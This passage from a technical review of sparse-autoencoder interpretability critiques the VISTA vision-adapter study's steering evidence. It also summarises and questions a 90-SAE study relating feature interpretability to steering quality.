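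This test also covers few features. COCO has 80 kinds of object, so the edits can draw on about 80 concepts, while each Gemma dictionary has 16,384 features. Kravets and colleagues also show examples with more abstract directions. For example, adding "sadness" to the patches that cover a dog changed the model's answer about whether the dog is happy from yes to no. They selected these examples and give no success rate for them.

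### Training and scoring with the same SAEs

VISTA's constraint trains the adapter to produce tokens that particular SAEs can reconstruct, and Kravets and colleagues then use the same SAEs to measure the matching rate. The adapter might therefore have learned to suit the SAEs without making the tokens more meaningful to the language model. Kravets and colleagues ask whether the alignment is "merely an artifact of the matching rate metric". They address this with the steering test, which measures the language model's output rather than the SAE's activations.

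The objection is weaker than it first seems, even without steering, because the training loss uses neither labels nor verdicts. The loss also covers only the first five layers. Training did not use the SAEs of the later layers, so their matching rates are a partly independent test.

Steering provides a different kind of evidence. In VISTA, steering with a direction that the SAE learned from text about dogs makes the model describe a dog in a particular part of a picture, which is hard to explain if the constrained tokens merely satisfy the SAE's reconstruction loss. The same edit has almost no effect with DINOv2 and an adapter trained without the constraint.

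However, the steering test is not fully independent, because its directions come from the same SAEs and the edited layers all lie within the constrained range. A better test would take the directions from another source, such as a larger Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer, or the difference between the average text vectors for "cat" and "dog". If those directions worked equally well, that would mean the constraint had moved the visual tokens towards text in general, whereas if only the original SAE's directions worked, it would mean the tokens had adapted to that SAE.

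The length of the tokens could also contribute to the difference. A step of 10 changes a short vector much more than a long one. The reconstruction loss grows with the square of a token's length, so training with the constraint favors shorter tokens from the adapter. Kravets and colleagues give a single coefficient for all conditions and do not report token lengths. Part of the improvement could therefore come from shorter tokens being easier to push in any direction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the constraint should have shortened CLIP's tokens too, and steering them in Gemma-2-2B-it did not improve. Scaling each step to the length of the token would show how much of the improvement comes from token length.

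The choice of layers may also put the unconstrained model at a disadvantage. Its labels fit best in late layers, but the researchers edited its tokens in early ones. Late edits might work better, or they might come too late, after the model has finished processing the image.

Another possible explanation is that the edit bypasses the image and just makes the model write about dogs. Kravets and colleagues tested this on one picture of a cat on a couch. When they applied the cat-to-dog change to the visual tokens, the model described a dog on a couch with a pillow. When they steered the text instead, it described a dog running in a park without the image, and a dog playing in the grass beside a cat with the image present. Only the first description kept the couch, which supports their interpretation, but one picture is not enough to tell how often this happens.

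### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

VISTA compares one pair of adapters at a time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for a general relationship between interpretability and steering in text models. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features apiece, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The SAEs covered five types and six levels of sparsity, and all the SAEs for a given model were trained on the same middle layer.

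The researchers measured interpretability with the automated score described above. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answered an instruction, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept appears ($C$), whether the text still addresses the instruction ($I$), and whether it is fluent ($L$). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

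$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/L}$$

The combined score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a fluent and relevant answer that ignores the concept scores 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tested 100 features, using five instructions to choose the strength of the edit and five others to measure the result.

They then compared every pair of SAEs with Kendall's rank coefficient. If $n_c$ is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, and $n_d$ is the number in which it steers worse, then without ties

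$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d}$$

Over 4,005 pairs of SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two properties were unrelated.

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau$ was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token. It fell to 0.18 at 160 active features, and at 520 and 820 it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. In Gemma-2-2B alone, $\tau$ was 0.22, which is also compatible with no relationship. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser SAEs often have more interpretable features, so some of the overall association may come from sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average $\tau$ fell to 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

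Wang and colleagues also claim that the relationship disappears for the most effective features. They selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next word, which raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. For the selected features, they report a $\tau$ of −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067.

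That coefficient, however, relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises the steering score of a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.20. Both gain 100%, so interpretability does not predict the gain, but the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs do not gain a larger percentage from selecting features, but interpretability could still matter for steering after selection.

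Choosing a small set of features more than doubled the steering score, while knowing the average interpretability of two SAEs raised the accuracy of guessing which one steers better only from 50% to 65%. Testing individual features is therefore likely to be more useful for controlling a model than comparing dictionary averages.

Wang and colleagues did not use images or the matching rate, so their result is only indirect evidence about it. Kravets and colleagues could compare the matching rate with steering directly, because they have both scores for 18 models (nine combinations, each with and without the constraint). With so few models, they could detect only a fairly strong relationship. Wang and colleagues found that for groups of 18 SAEs, chance alone produces values of $\tau$ between about −0.33 and 0.33.
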